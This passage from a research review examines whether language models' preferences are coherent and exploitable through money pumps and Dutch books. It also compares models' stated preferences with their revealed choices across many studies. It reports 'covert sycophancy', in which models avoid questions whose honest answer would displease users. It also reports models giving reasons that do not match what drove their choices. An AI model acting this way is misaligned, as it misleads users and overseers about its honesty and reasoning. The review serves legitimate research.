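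Goldstein's argument is stronger when there are many options. The 500 outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues used contain about 20.7 million triples. If one triple in a thousand were cyclic, an exploiter would have about 20,000 to choose from, but would still have to find one. A model could avoid all cycles only if something linked its choices across all those triples. The success of fitted utilities in predicting new choices suggests that something does link them, largely but not perfectly.

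Semantic coherence is also a doubtful premise. Nothing in the architecture makes a model's answers about pairs agree with its answers about full rankings, and several of the studies below found that models answer logically related questions inconsistently. Evidence that models are incoherent supports Goldstein's conclusion but weakens one of his premises. A model that reasons before answering may also choose from each pair by a rule, such as taking the cheaper item, in which case its uncertainty about a full ranking doesn't affect the choice.

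Even if the other premises hold, the last one limits the conclusion to a model's behavior across many separate conversations. Goldstein concedes that an agent may avoid being money-pumped within one continuous context, because it can read its earlier answers.

### Random choice is enough

An exploiter who can make every offer in a fresh context can money-pump a model even if its preferences aren't circular. Suppose the model with utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0 for tasks A, B and C holds C, and a ledger outside the context records what it holds. The exploiter offers A in exchange for C plus a small fee, and repeats the offer in new contexts until the model accepts. He then offers C in exchange for A plus a fee in the same way. The model chooses A over C 73% of the time, so the first trade takes an average of 1/0.73, or about 1.4, offers, and the trade back takes 1/0.27, or about 3.7. After an average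 of about 5.1 offers, the model holds C again and has paid two fees.

If the model picks the better option with probability p, a round trip takes an average of 1/p + 1/(1 − p) = 1/(p(1 − p)) offers. That is four offers when p is 50% and about 101 when p is 99%. A model that nearly always picks the better option therefore loses money slowly, but it still loses money if making offers costs the exploiter nothing. Halving the temperature in the example lengthens the round trip from 5.1 offers to 9.5.

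These figures assume that the fee is too small to change the choice. A noticeable fee is worth more to the exploiter but slows the trading. If it lowers the utility of accepting by 0.5, equal to the gap between A and B, the round trip takes about 7.1 offers. Some offers will still succeed, because the Bradley-Terry formula never gives a probability of exactly zero. A real model might depart from the formula here and refuse any exchange that carries a fee.

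A model that always chose its most likely answer would not lose money this way. It would accept A for C, paying at most one fee for something it prefers, and then refuse every offer to go back. Goldstein's argument therefore applies to greedy selection, where an exploiter needs a real cycle in the model's preferences. The argument from randomness applies to sampling, where repeating the offers in fresh contexts is enough.

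Fresh contexts are common in practice. A company that lets a chatbot exchange goods on its behalf will normally start a new conversation for each customer, and one person can pose as many customers. The company would need a safeguard outside the model, such as software that logs trades and blocks any that would reverse a recent one.

### How often models' choices form cycles

Wang and colleagues measured how often the revealed preferences of twenty models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, contained cycles. The models chose which of two questions to answer, or which of two occupational tasks to start. Wang and colleagues then calculated the share of triples that formed a cycle, using every triple of options in which they had compared all three pairs. They compared questions only within 20 groups of ten, which gives 2,400 triples per model, and tasks only within 20 groups of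 nine, which gives 1,680.

Three pairwise choices have eight possible outcomes, two of which are cycles, so a model choosing at random would produce cycles 25% of the time. On the questions, the cycle rate fell as models scored higher on a general index of capability, with a correlation of −0.67 between the index and the logarithm of the rate. Part of this trend came from models biased toward one position, either the first option shown or the second. Without the six most biased models, the correlation was −0.60, and a second measure, based only on the models' rank order, was no longer statistically significant. On the occupational tasks, removing seven biased models left almost no trend, with a correlation of −0.25.

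Wang and colleagues prefer the figures for all twenty models, because choices that run in a circle are incoherent whatever causes them. That view is reasonable if the question is whether someone could exploit the model, since an exploiter usually writes the offer and can put the item he wants the model to take in the favoured position. Among models that didn't reason before answering, the average bias on the occupational tasks was equivalent to odds of about 11 to 1 between two equally attractive options. A bias that strong would outweigh the utility gap between A and C in the three-task example, so even a model that always took its most likely answer would swap C for A and then A for C. In models that could reason first, the average was about 1.8 to 1, too weak to reverse that choice. But these models were choosing between tasks, and their bias might differ when one option is to keep what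 they have.

Noise also affects cycle rates. If the researcher asks about each pair once, the three tasks with utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0 produce a cycle 21% of the time, close to the coin-flipper's 25%. In Goldstein's example the rate is 28%. Halving the temperature in the three-task example cuts the rate from 21% to 13% without changing which option the model favours in any pair. Wang and colleagues found that more capable models had stronger preferences, so the lower cycle rates of these models may largely reflect more decisive choices. That would still make a model harder to exploit, but it would not show whether the remaining cycles are systematic.

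A researcher has to repeat each question to separate circular preferences from noise. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) did this in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* with ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3, which are now mainly of historical interest. They used five sets of gambles from earlier experiments on people, including three from a 1969 study by the psychologist Amos Tversky. Neighbouring gambles in a set differ only slightly. For example, one offers a 7/24 chance of $5.00 and the next an 8/24 chance of $4.75. Each model saw every pair in both orders, in six formats and with ten random seeds, for a total of 60,000 trials across the ten models.

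They compared the answers with two definitions of noisy but transitive choice. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that if the model picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, it also picks A over C at least half the time. The mixture model requires only that the choices could come from drawing a transitive ranking at random before each answer. Goldstein's example satisfies the mixture model but violates weak stochastic transitivity, so his argument predicts that the answers will do the same.

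Song and colleagues found little sign of intransitive preferences. Across 300 combinations of model, gamble set and format, they found substantial evidence against weak stochastic transitivity in one and against the mixture model in ten. All eleven violations came from models with chat or instruction training, seven of them from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct. Six of the eleven occurred in questions that showed prizes with a dollar sign and chances as percentages.

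However, a model could pass this test by always naming the first gamble. Song and colleagues pooled the two orders of each pair, so such a model would appear to choose each option half the time, which satisfies both definitions. This may partly explain why the untrained base models did so well. According to research reviewed in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026), people's intransitive choices tend to involve options of nearly equal value, and gross violations are rare once the analysis allows for noise.

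In all of these experiments, models made one choice at a time. Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper (2025) came closer to exploitation in *Dutch Books and Money Pumps*. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, reports that they observed models' intransitive orderings and incoherent probabilities to be directly exploitable, because one can construct money pumps and Dutch books from them. He doesn't say whether they offered a model the trades one after another. A pump constructed from separate answers shows what a model would lose if it acted on each of them, but not whether it would accept the third trade with the first two in its context. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Song and colleagues offered a model a full circuit of trades in one context, so their cycle rates don't show this either. Song and colleagues name choices across a history as a subject for later work.

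### Prices that do not add up

An agent with a transitive ranking can still lose money if it also states prices. Suppose it ranks C above B and B above A. It would pay $50 to exchange A for B and $30 to exchange B for C, but would accept $60 to exchange C for A. After all three exchanges, it has A again and is $20 poorer.

Ford and colleagues tested for this kind of inconsistency in six models. They told each model what a user wanted in a flight, an apartment or a hotel. For some questions, they asked for the most the user would pay for an item. For others, they gave two items with their prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the user indifferent between them. If a model's answers all reflect one set of dollar values, the price change it gives for two offers should equal the sum of the changes it gives along any chain of offers linking them. It should also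 equal the difference between the most the user would pay for each item, after adjusting for the listed prices.

The answers departed widely from the best-fitting set of values, particularly between the two kinds of question. Ford and colleagues averaged repeated answers and tested for gaps that sampling noise could not explain, so randomness isn't the main cause. The models were estimating somebody else's preferences, and no money changed hands. But a shopping agent would buy things based on such estimates, and a seller who could control which kind of question the agent asked itself might profit from the gap.

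Economists have a related test for choices from a budget. Suppose a shopper spends $4 on two loaves when bread costs $2 and apples cost $1, and on another day spends $4 on two apples when the prices are reversed. These choices contradict each other, because on each day the shopper could have had the other bundle for $2. A trader who bought each bundle on the day it was cheap and sold it to the shopper on the day it was expensive would make $4 out of the shopper's $8. Andrews explains that choices are free of such contradictions exactly when some utility function could produce them, a result known as Afriat's theorem. When choices do contain contradictions, a money-pump index measures how much a trader could in principle extract.

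A common score for this test, the critical cost efficiency index, measures how far the budgets must shrink before the contradictions disappear. Consistent choices score 1, and the shopper above scores 0.5. Andrews reports that GPT-3.5 averaged more than 0.997 in a 2023 study by Chen and colleagues, better than people in comparable experiments. That study used only two goods and a limited number of budgets, and Andrews expects richer settings to be harder. He also cites a 2025 study by Wen in which giving a model a specialist role, such as economist or biotechnology expert, made its choices substantially less consistent.

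### Dutch books against a model's forecasts

Researchers have measured models' exposure to Dutch books more precisely than their exposure to money pumps. Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of stated probabilities is open to a Dutch book exactly when no single probability distribution fits them all. A researcher can therefore look for a guaranteed profit without knowing how the events turned out.

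Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, applied this to forecasts of stock returns. They showed a model 60 days of returns for an unnamed stock and asked about the next day. They divided the possible returns into four bands, with edges at zero and at one standard deviation on either side. The four bands can be combined into 14 events that are neither impossible nor certain, such as "the return falls in one of the two middle bands". The model gave a probability for each event in a separate session.

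A linear program, a standard method for finding the best solution under constraints, then looks for the most profitable set of bets. It computes

max over b of min over j of Σ_i b_i (M_ij − p_i), with Σ_i |b_i| ≤ 1.

Here p_i is the model's probability for event i, b_i is the stake on that event (negative for a bet against it), and M_ij is 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 otherwise. The program finds the set of bets, with total stakes of no more than one dollar, that gives the bettor the highest profit in the worst outcome. If this guaranteed profit is zero, the probabilities are coherent.

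In one especially incoherent case, the model gave a probability of 0.4000 that the return would fall in the band just below zero and 0.3833 that it would fall in the band just above, which add up to 0.7833, but it gave 0.8167 that the return would fall in either band. A bettor can buy a $1 bet on each band for a total of 78.33 cents and sell a $1 bet on the two combined for 81.67 cents. Whatever the stock does, the payouts cancel and the bettor keeps 3.34 cents, or about 1.1 cents for each of the three $1 bets. Raising the probability of each band by about 0.011 and lowering the combined probability by the same amount would remove the contradiction, so the same figure also measures how far the model is from coherence.

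Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models on 100 combinations of stock and date. The average guaranteed profit ranged from about 0.2 cents per dollar staked for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to about 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the models that did worse than GPT-OSS-120B, so coherence doesn't simply follow general capability. Accuracy varied much less, with average squared forecast errors between 0.197 and 0.216, but the more coherent models tended to be more accurate.

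Randomness explains little of this incoherence, at least in GPT-OSS-120B, which gave the same answer in all five repetitions 95% of the time. Averaging the repetitions reduced the incoherence only modestly. It is mostly a stable feature of how the model answers separate questions, so turning off sampling wouldn't remove it.

Asking all 14 questions in one prompt reduced the guaranteed profit almost to zero, about what rounding would produce. This fits Goldstein's concession about a single context, because a model given all the events at once can make its numbers add up. Pairing each event with its opposite also improved coherence, but pairing events with looser logical connections made it worse.

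Andrews and Sarkar added an irrelevant note from the person requesting the forecast, who mentioned drinking coffee, having a phone battery at 70%, or having a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. Most of these notes made the answers less coherent, some by a factor of ten. A trader who can talk to a forecasting model could therefore make it easier to exploit before placing any bets. Nobody in the experiment bet against the models, so the profits are hypothetical and measure how inconsistent the answers were.

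*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tests whether models give consistent probabilities for related future events, such as whether a film will score at least 95% on a review site. It checks for three kinds of contradiction: different probabilities for two descriptions of the same event, probabilities that fail to sum to one, and a higher probability for an event than for a broader one that includes it. Models answer the questions first in separate chats and then in a single chat, where consistency is a weaker requirement because the model can see its previous answers. The paper also tests how models update on new evidence. Models without reasoning generally broke the rules of probability when updating, but reasoning and the ability to run code improved their performance drastically.

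### Agents built from several components

Many agents divide a task among several models or several calls to one model, and no component sees the whole task. Such an agent can be incoherent even if each component is coherent. Kotawala (2026), in *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent*, gives the example of four specialists forecasting which sector will produce the largest stock-market debut by an American AI start-up in 2026. Each specialist sees one sector and gives a reasonable-looking probability. The sectors cover every possibility and don't overlap, so the four probabilities should sum to 1, but they sum to 2.50. An agent that bought a bet paying $1 on each sector at those prices would spend $2.50 and receive $1.

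Kotawala proves that an agent built from coherent components is guaranteed to be coherent only if the questions its different components answer are logically unrelated. To see how often incoherence arises otherwise, he had Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 70B answer sets of related questions. He corrected each model's answers to make them coherent, then assembled new sets by taking the answer to each question from a randomly chosen model. The assembled answers were incoherent in 94% of sets where exactly one of several outcomes must happen, 66% of sets made up of a statement and its denial, 43% of sets involving "or" and 33% of sets involving "and".

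Differences between the models account for only part of this. When Kotawala used four runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of four different models, between 22% and 60% of the discrepancy remained, depending on the type of question. It also remained at temperature zero. With a stronger panel that included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the discrepancies in sets of exclusive outcomes were 39% smaller on average, but slightly more of the sets were incoherent. Most of the evidence comes from this simulated division of labour. In a smaller test, a planner model chose the specialist for each question and wrote the specialist's instructions. All 20 sets of answers were still incoherent, though by about half as much as under random assignment.

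The average discrepancy fell by about 40% when each specialist received the full list of outcomes, the other specialists' answers and the requirement that the probabilities sum to one. Asking another model to combine the answers worked better, but left a sizeable discrepancy in 15% of sets. Ordinary arithmetic removed the discrepancy completely, although someone has to tell the software how the questions are related. For exclusive outcomes, the software usually needs only to subtract an equal share of the excess from each forecast, which is 0.375 for each of the four forecasts in the start-up example. A planner that used a strong reasoning model and could query the specialists repeatedly also produced coherent answers in all 200 trials, but required nearly seven times as many calls.

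If the components trade from one account, their owner bears the loss when their forecasts disagree, even if they are treated as separate forecasters whose probabilities need not match. It is also unclear whether a model should give the same probabilities in different roles, so Andrews recommends testing coherence within a single role.

The same division of labour can produce a money pump even when each component's preferences are consistent. Suppose one component ranks the options A, B, C and handles exchanges between A and B. A second ranks them B, C, A and handles exchanges between B and C, and a third ranks them C, A, B and handles exchanges between C and A. Each follows its transitive ranking without randomness. Together they will exchange B for A, A for C and C for B, paying a fee each time.

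## Whether actions match answers to isolated questions

A model's stated preferences are useful to someone delegating a task mainly if they predict what the model will do. To test this, researchers compare what a model says it prefers in general with what it chooses in a particular situation. They disagree about how real the situation has to be. Some describe an emergency and ask the model what it would do. Others make the model carry out the task it picked, or attach a price to its choice.

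A model's answers and actions can differ even if it chooses with the same probabilities in both settings, because its choices vary from run to run. Suppose a model picks task A over task C 73% of the time, both when it answers a question and when it has to do the work. One answer and one action will then agree with probability 0.73² + 0.27², or about 61%. In the other 39% of cases, the model will seem to act against its stated preference, although the two choice probabilities are identical. A study therefore has to compare probabilities, or rankings built from many answers, and it helps to know how often the model makes the same choice when a trial is repeated.

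### General principles and concrete scenarios

Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, asked models whether they endorsed a general principle and then described situations in which it applied. They wrote 23 general questions about morality, risk, fairness, reciprocity, dating and other topics. One asked whether it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. The matching scenarios put the model in control of a car that would hit five pedestrians unless it swerved into someone else. They asked each general question in ten paraphrases and changed one feature of a scenario at a time. They recommend a new chat for each prompt, because a model's earlier answer in the same chat often influences it to answer consistently.

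Their simpler measure of deviation is

D = |P(principle in the scenarios) − P(principle in general)|

The first probability is the share of scenarios in which the model chose the option that fits the principle, and the second is the share of paraphrases in which it endorsed the principle. D averaged 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On one question about risk, D reached its maximum of 1 for GPT-4.1, which always endorsed a principle in general and never followed it in the scenarios. Chance accounts for part of the averages. If a model were evenly split between two principles in both settings, D would still average about 0.18 with ten answers per setting.

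Gu and colleagues also calculated the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. With p for the general answers, q for the scenarios and the sum running over the two principles, it is

KL = Σ q log(q/p)

GPT-4.1's divergence averaged 0.697 and Gemini's 0.424. They conclude that context changes GPT's internal reasoning more deeply, but that goes too far, since D and the divergence are both calculated from the same counts of outputs. D is 0.4 whether support for a principle falls from 90% to 50% or rises from 50% to 90%, but the divergence is 0.51 for the fall and 0.37 for the rise. GPT-4.1 could therefore have scored higher simply because its general answers were more one-sided.

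GPT-4.1 said that sacrificing one life to save five was acceptable, and it swerved into one bystander to save five. When swerving would kill two, it stayed on course, explaining that the two would not otherwise have been at risk. That was also true of the single bystander, so the explanation does not account for the change.

In another case, GPT-4.1 agreed that people put looks before money when choosing a partner. In the role of Peter, it chose the more attractive woman over the one with the higher income. In the role of Kate, whose looks and income were the same as Peter's, it chose the richer man and gave compatibility as the reason. Changing the character's gender changed the choice, but the explanation never mentioned gender. This is good evidence of a stereotype but weaker evidence of a gap between stated and revealed preferences, because the general question was about what people do,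 not what the model prefers.

A scenario about pay has a similar weakness. GPT-4.1 agreed that pay should depend on contribution, then had to explain why someone who had contributed 5% less than the others was insisting on equal bonuses. It attributed the demand to self-interest when a colleague made it, but to the difficulty of measuring performance when GPT-4.1 itself did. These explanations favor the model, but it could judge motives this way and still hold that pay should depend on contribution.

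Gu and colleagues measured whether a model's answers to general questions agree with its answers to specific ones. This matters to anyone who writes a general policy for an agent. But Wang and colleagues object that such scenarios are only hypothetical, so the comparison doesn't show what the agent would do.

### Forced choices and neutral answers

Gu and colleagues excluded a third model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from the comparison because it gave neutral replies to about 84% of the general questions, even though the prompts demanded one of two answers. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) examined how much the treatment of such replies matters.

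They ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity, in two ways for each of 24 models. They got a stated ranking by asking the model which of two values should take priority when the two conflict. They got a second ranking from up to 3,000 dilemmas in which the model had to choose between two actions, for example as an AI system monitoring a clinical trial. Each choice counted as a win for the values behind the chosen action and a loss for those behind the other. They then compared the two rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other.

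In the forced format, the model had to pick one of two options. In the expanded format, it could also answer that the two were equal or that it depended. Mahajan and colleagues dropped these neutral answers before building the rankings.

| Question about values | Dilemmas | Correlation between the two rankings | Link between that correlation and capability (16 models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced | Forced | Varies widely between models | −0.20 |
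| Expanded | Forced | Higher, for example up from about 0.2 to about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B | 0.58 |
| Expanded | Expanded | Near zero or negative for many models | −0.04 |

The same model can therefore appear to ignore its stated values, follow them fairly closely or have no consistent relation to them, depending on which answers are allowed. Only the middle format shows a statistically significant link with capability, with more capable models following their stated values more closely.

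These changes arise because a model with no view on whether privacy outranks justice must still name one in the forced format, and its more or less arbitrary answer goes into the ranking. The expanded format removes such answers, but it also leaves less data. Asking about every ordered pair of the 16 values in five wordings takes 1,200 questions. The most decisive model gave neutral answers to 48% of them, which leaves about 620. A model that was neutral 95% of the time would leave only 60 answers for ranking all 16 values. In the dilemmas, some small Mistral models chose a neutral option almost every time. A correlation near zero in the last format therefore often reflects too little data, and does not show that a model acts against its values.

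Any report of a gap therefore needs to include the options the model had and the share of neutral answers. The middle format seems the fairest comparison for an agent, because an agent often has to act one way or the other, while there is little reason to make a model state a preference it doesn't have. If the agent can stop and ask its user, though, forcing a choice in the dilemmas overstates how much it would decide alone.

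Mahajan and colleagues also tried to close the gap by giving each model its own stated ranking and telling it to follow that ranking strictly in the dilemmas. The correlation rarely improved, and it fell consistently in the Claude models. In earlier work that they cite, Liu and colleagues found that a similar instruction improved agreement by about 23% with three values but only about 4% with six. So the absence of the model's earlier answers when it faces a dilemma does not fully explain this kind of mismatch.

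### The reasons models give

A model's explanation of a choice is also a stated preference about what matters in that choice. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) compared the reasons models gave for their choices with the reasons that best predicted those choices. In one set of problems, the model chose between two drugs rated low, medium or high for efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, with neither drug better on every count. It gave its choice and the attribute it reported as most important. Other problems concerned public policies and software. The study tested GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each in a version that reasoned at length and one that did not.

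For each model, Freedman and Toni fitted a weight β_f to each attribute f:

log[P(A)/(1 − P(A))] = β_0 + Σ_f β_f d_f

Here d_f is the number of levels by which option A beats option B on that attribute. Suppose efficacy has a weight of 1.5 and safety a weight of 1, and drug A is one level better on efficacy but two levels worse on safety. Efficacy then contributes 1.5 in favour of A and safety 2 in favour of B. If the drugs are otherwise equal and β_0 is zero, the model should choose B about 62% of the time, mainly because of safety.

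Freedman and Toni fitted weights to models' choices on 400 problems, and these weights predicted 80.4% of the choices on 100 new ones. The attribute that the model named matched the one with the largest fitted weight only 61.0% of the time. The models were not naming attributes at random, because when durability was replaced with the symmetry of the packaging or the thickness of the label's border, they named the irrelevant attribute in at most 0.3% of cases.

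Part of the mismatch comes from choices in which the top attributes were nearly tied. Freedman and Toni sorted the choices by how far the strongest attribute was ahead of the next. The attribute the model named differed from the one that drove the choice 42.0% of the time in the closest quarter, but only 11.0% in the clearest quarter. Noise in the models' answers also contributes. Across equivalent versions of the same problem, the attributes a model named agreed in only 62.4% of pairs. At that rate, even the best fixed guess for each problem would match only between 62% and 79% of the named attributes, so the 61.0% match should be compared with that range rather than with 100%.

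A further test suggests that a real difference remains. In 314 cases where the named attribute and the fitted driver differed, Freedman and Toni deleted one or the other from the problem. Deleting the driver changed the choice in 59.2% of cases, compared with 36.0% for the named attribute. Some choices would have changed anyway, since they also varied between equivalent prompts, but that should affect both figures. When the two differed, the fitted weights were a better guide to the model's choices than the named attribute.

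### Costs inferred from medical decisions

When an agent has to act under uncertainty, its choice depends on both what it believes and how much it minds each kind of mistake. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) separated the two in decisions about structural heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever and infant crying. They tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout, in three steps:

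1. They gave the model a patient's details and asked for the probability that the patient had the condition.
2. They separately asked it to decide about the same patient. It could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision.
3. They looked for the costs of a false alarm, a missed case and a deferral that best explained the decisions, given the stated probabilities.

If p is the probability of illness, the expected costs are

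- (1 − p) × c_FP for diagnosing the condition,
- p × c_FN for ruling it out,
- c_D for deferring.

A softmax over these costs, like the one that turns logits into probabilities, gives the probability of each decision, with lower-cost decisions more likely. Only the ratios between the costs are meaningful. If a missed case costs four times as much as a false alarm, and a deferral costs half as much as a false alarm, a perfectly consistent decision-maker would rule out the condition when p is below 12.5%, defer when p is between 12.5% and 50%, and diagnose it when p is above 50%.

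Yamin and colleagues then counted how often the models' decisions minimized the fitted costs. They also asked the models to describe their own costs, both for the task as a whole and for particular patients, and repeated the count with those.

| Model | Fitted costs | Self-described costs, whole task | Self-described costs, particular patients | Fitted costs, own probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
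| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82.2% | 24.2% | 28.0% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 74.6% | 58.0% | 57.9% | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 73.1% | 41.2% | 32.4% | 94.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61.3% | 54.8% | 60.4% | 85.0% |

In three of the four rows, the models' descriptions of how bad each kind of error is are poor guides to their decisions. The models often described a missed case as worse, relative to a false alarm, than their decisions implied. Yamin and colleagues chose the fitted values to match the decisions, which gives those values an advantage, but fitting only two ratios leaves little room to fit noise. By contrast, the values Llama 4 Scout gave for particular patients did almost as well as the fitted ones, so the larger problem is that no set of values describes its decisions closely.

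A high score in the first column can also be misleading. In some tasks, models deferred almost every time. A very small penalty for deferring explains that perfectly, but we can infer little from it about how the models would weigh a missed case against a false alarm if they had to decide.

For the last column, the prompts included the probability the model had given in a separate context. This number added no new information about the patient, yet the models became more decisive and the fitted cost of deferral rose. Under the usual theory, reminding an agent of its own belief should not change its costs. The fitted costs therefore depend on the style of prompt as well as the model, and they may not apply to another prompt about the same patients.

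Telling a model which costs to use usually moved its fitted cost ratios towards the requested ones, but some fell short and others overshot. The ratios moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning. Yamin and colleagues predicted how much each instruction would improve the model's decisions if the model adopted it fully, and these predictions correlated at 0.56 with the actual improvement. When the researchers used the fitted costs instead of the requested ones, the correlation rose to 0.91.

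No patient's treatment depended on these decisions, so they are still hypothetical by the standard of Wang and colleagues. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* comes closer to studying choices with consequences by using games with payoffs. It fits preferences to a model's answers to separate questions, then predicts the model's choices in the last round of each game, when there are no later rounds to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about the model's own monetary payoff. Errors about the partner's payoff and an environmental outcome varied by game and model. Preferences fitted to answers can therefore fail to predict choices in a game even when the model has no need to plan ahead.

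### Tasks the model has to carry out

In August 2026, Wang and colleagues published three forced-choice experiments with twenty models, on the length of a task, the type of question and the type of occupational work. Each model had to start on whatever it picked.

In the first experiment, each model chose between doing a shorter version of a task and one with twice as many items. Three tasks were tedious (converting temperatures, sorting words alphabetically and writing Roman numerals) and three were creative (writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms). Each model made 900 choices, which for most tasks ranged from 5 items versus 10 to 80 versus 160.

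To distinguish an aversion to tedium from a general preference for writing less, Wang and colleagues fitted separate curves for tedious and creative tasks, showing how the chance of choosing the short version depends on its length in tokens. They averaged each curve over the same range of lengths and subtracted the creative average from the tedious one. A positive difference means that the model avoids tedium in particular. The difference was usually positive, and it grew with capability. Its correlation with a general capability index was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering and 0.58, which is not statistically significant, among nine that did not reason. The more capable reasoning models also tended to choose longer creative tasks, so a general preference for writing less does not explain the pattern.

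The second experiment used 200 questions in ten categories. Wang and colleagues took 180 from the website Quora. For the other 20, which they call "leisure" questions, they started with essays that models had written when free to write anything, and had a model write a question that each essay could answer. Nearly every model preferred the leisure questions, followed by requests to explain a concept or solve a technical problem. Requests for product recommendations and ethical judgments were unpopular with all twenty models. The gap between a model's favourite and least favourite categories typically implied that it would choose the favourite about 97% of the time. The leisure questions were the only ones written by a model, so their style may have contributed to their appeal.

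In a larger set of 514 questions, Wang and colleagues estimated the effect of one feature at a time while holding the others constant. They report the effects in Elo points, the scale used for chess ratings, which convert into choice probabilities. If two questions were otherwise equally attractive, a model would choose

- one to which an honest answer would probably be unwelcome about 14% of the time,
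- an obscene one about 6% of the time,
- one with a high risk of harm about 33% of the time,
- one to which an answer could be very helpful about 76% of the time.

Wang and colleagues call the first result covert sycophancy, because the model avoids displeasing the user by answering something else. It is the clearest case here of conduct that a general question would probably miss, since a model that says it values honesty can behave this way without lying. However, the estimates depend on each model's own labels for the questions, and the models agreed only moderately on those labels.

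For the third experiment, Wang and colleagues used 180 tasks from GDPval, a benchmark of realistic professional work. They cut off each response after 300 tokens without warning the model. Professional, scientific and technical work was the most popular sector, and real estate was the least popular. Retail and finance were also unpopular. Models agreed less with one another about tasks than about questions. The median correlation between two models' rankings was 0.79 for question categories and 0.53 for work sectors. For individual items, it was 0.63 for questions and 0.46 for tasks. These figures compare different models' choices, so they don't measure whether a model's choices match its own words. Some of the drop in agreement may be measurement error, since the order of the options influenced choices between the long task descriptions more than choices between questions.

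Wang and colleagues' data allow a loose comparison between what models wrote and what they did when left to themselves. The data do not measure a gap between stated and revealed preferences, because the researchers did not ask the models about the same tasks hypothetically. Of 400 free essays, 336 were contemplative in tone, often on subjects such as memory or attention. When the same models had a terminal and web access, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical patterns, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. The taste for quiet reflection in a model's essays, which is also the source of the leisure questions, is a poor guide to what the model does with tools.

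Every forced choice in this study was also isolated. A model that chose to write 32 metaphors never had to decide whether to write more once those 32 were in its context. The study therefore cannot show whether the preferences would persist over a long task.

### Moving through an environment with costs

Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, let models act on their preferences repeatedly. They wanted to know whether a language model's welfare can be measured, assuming that a being with preferences is generally better off when it satisfies them. If the models' behaviour matched their stated preferences, that would support using both as measures of welfare.

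The researchers first asked Anthropic's models what they would most like to talk about, using three wordings and running each 100 times. They then wrote 20 letters for each model on the themes that came up most often in its replies. Next, they placed the model in a virtual building with four rooms off a hallway. One room held these letters, another held 20 coding problems, a third held 20 repetitive chores, and the fourth held 20 letters that criticised or belittled the model. The researchers randomly changed which room held which items between sessions, so that a consistent preference for one room could not be mistaken for a preference for the letters in it.

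Each session began with a tour in which the model saw the first 25 words of every letter and described each room in a sentence or two. It could then walk into any room, read letters or return to the hallway. After this free exploration, Tagliabue and Dung added costs and rewards to see whether the model would still visit the same rooms. Researchers use similar trade-offs to test how strongly an animal wants something. An animal that crosses an unpleasant area to reach food gives stronger evidence that it wants the food than one that eats what is in front of it.

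Tagliabue and Dung report reliable correlations between what the models said they liked and where they went, though the match was closer in some models and conditions than in others. They also gave models a questionnaire about well-being, and the answers generally changed when they altered the prompt without changing its meaning. They are uncertain whether they measured welfare at all, but note that one can read the results simply as evidence about behaviour.

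On that reading, this is the most direct comparison of words and actions among these studies, and the model's actions matched its stated preferences fairly well. Two features of the design probably improved the match. First, the themes came from the model's own most frequent answers, so the test involved strong preferences, for which Mahajan and colleagues also found better agreement. Second, the software put the model's descriptions of the rooms and a record of its recent actions into every later prompt, so a model that had described one room as philosophical and another as hostile had those words in its prompt each time it chose where to go. Successive visits to a room are also not independent evidence of a preference, since earlier visits may have encouraged later ones. The costs and rewards existed only inside the virtual building.

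### Rival explanations for a gap

When a model says that it prefers A and then chooses C, the two prompts may have asked different things. This is the most likely explanation for much of what Gu and colleagues found, because a claim about what people want in a partner does not clearly imply what Kate should do. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (Nair and Wang, 2025) tested whether models express the same values in short and long responses. It used small models from five families, including Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, which are now old. A model first chose an action in each of 1,360 everyday dilemmas. It then wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments about the same dilemma, beginning with those that appealed to the values it preferred. The values behind the short answers correlated only weakly with those in the long ones. The values in five-argument responses also agreed only weakly with those in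 longer responses, although the task differed only in length, so a weak correlation is not enough to show a conflict between words and actions.

Position bias can create a gap when the options appear in different places in the two prompts. In Wang and colleagues' data, Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured the second of two questions but the first of two occupational tasks. With equally attractive options, it would choose the second question about 84% of the time and the first task about 76% of the time. A researcher who always listed options in the same order could easily mistake this for a change of preference. Buchanan and Foster found that such failures are not fixed properties of a base model, so a correction estimated in one setting may not work in another. But position bias cannot explain every gap. Freedman and Toni showed each pair with the labels both ways round, and the mismatch between named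 and fitted attributes remained. In Gu and colleagues' example, Peter and Kate saw their options in the same order, and only Kate chose the richer partner.

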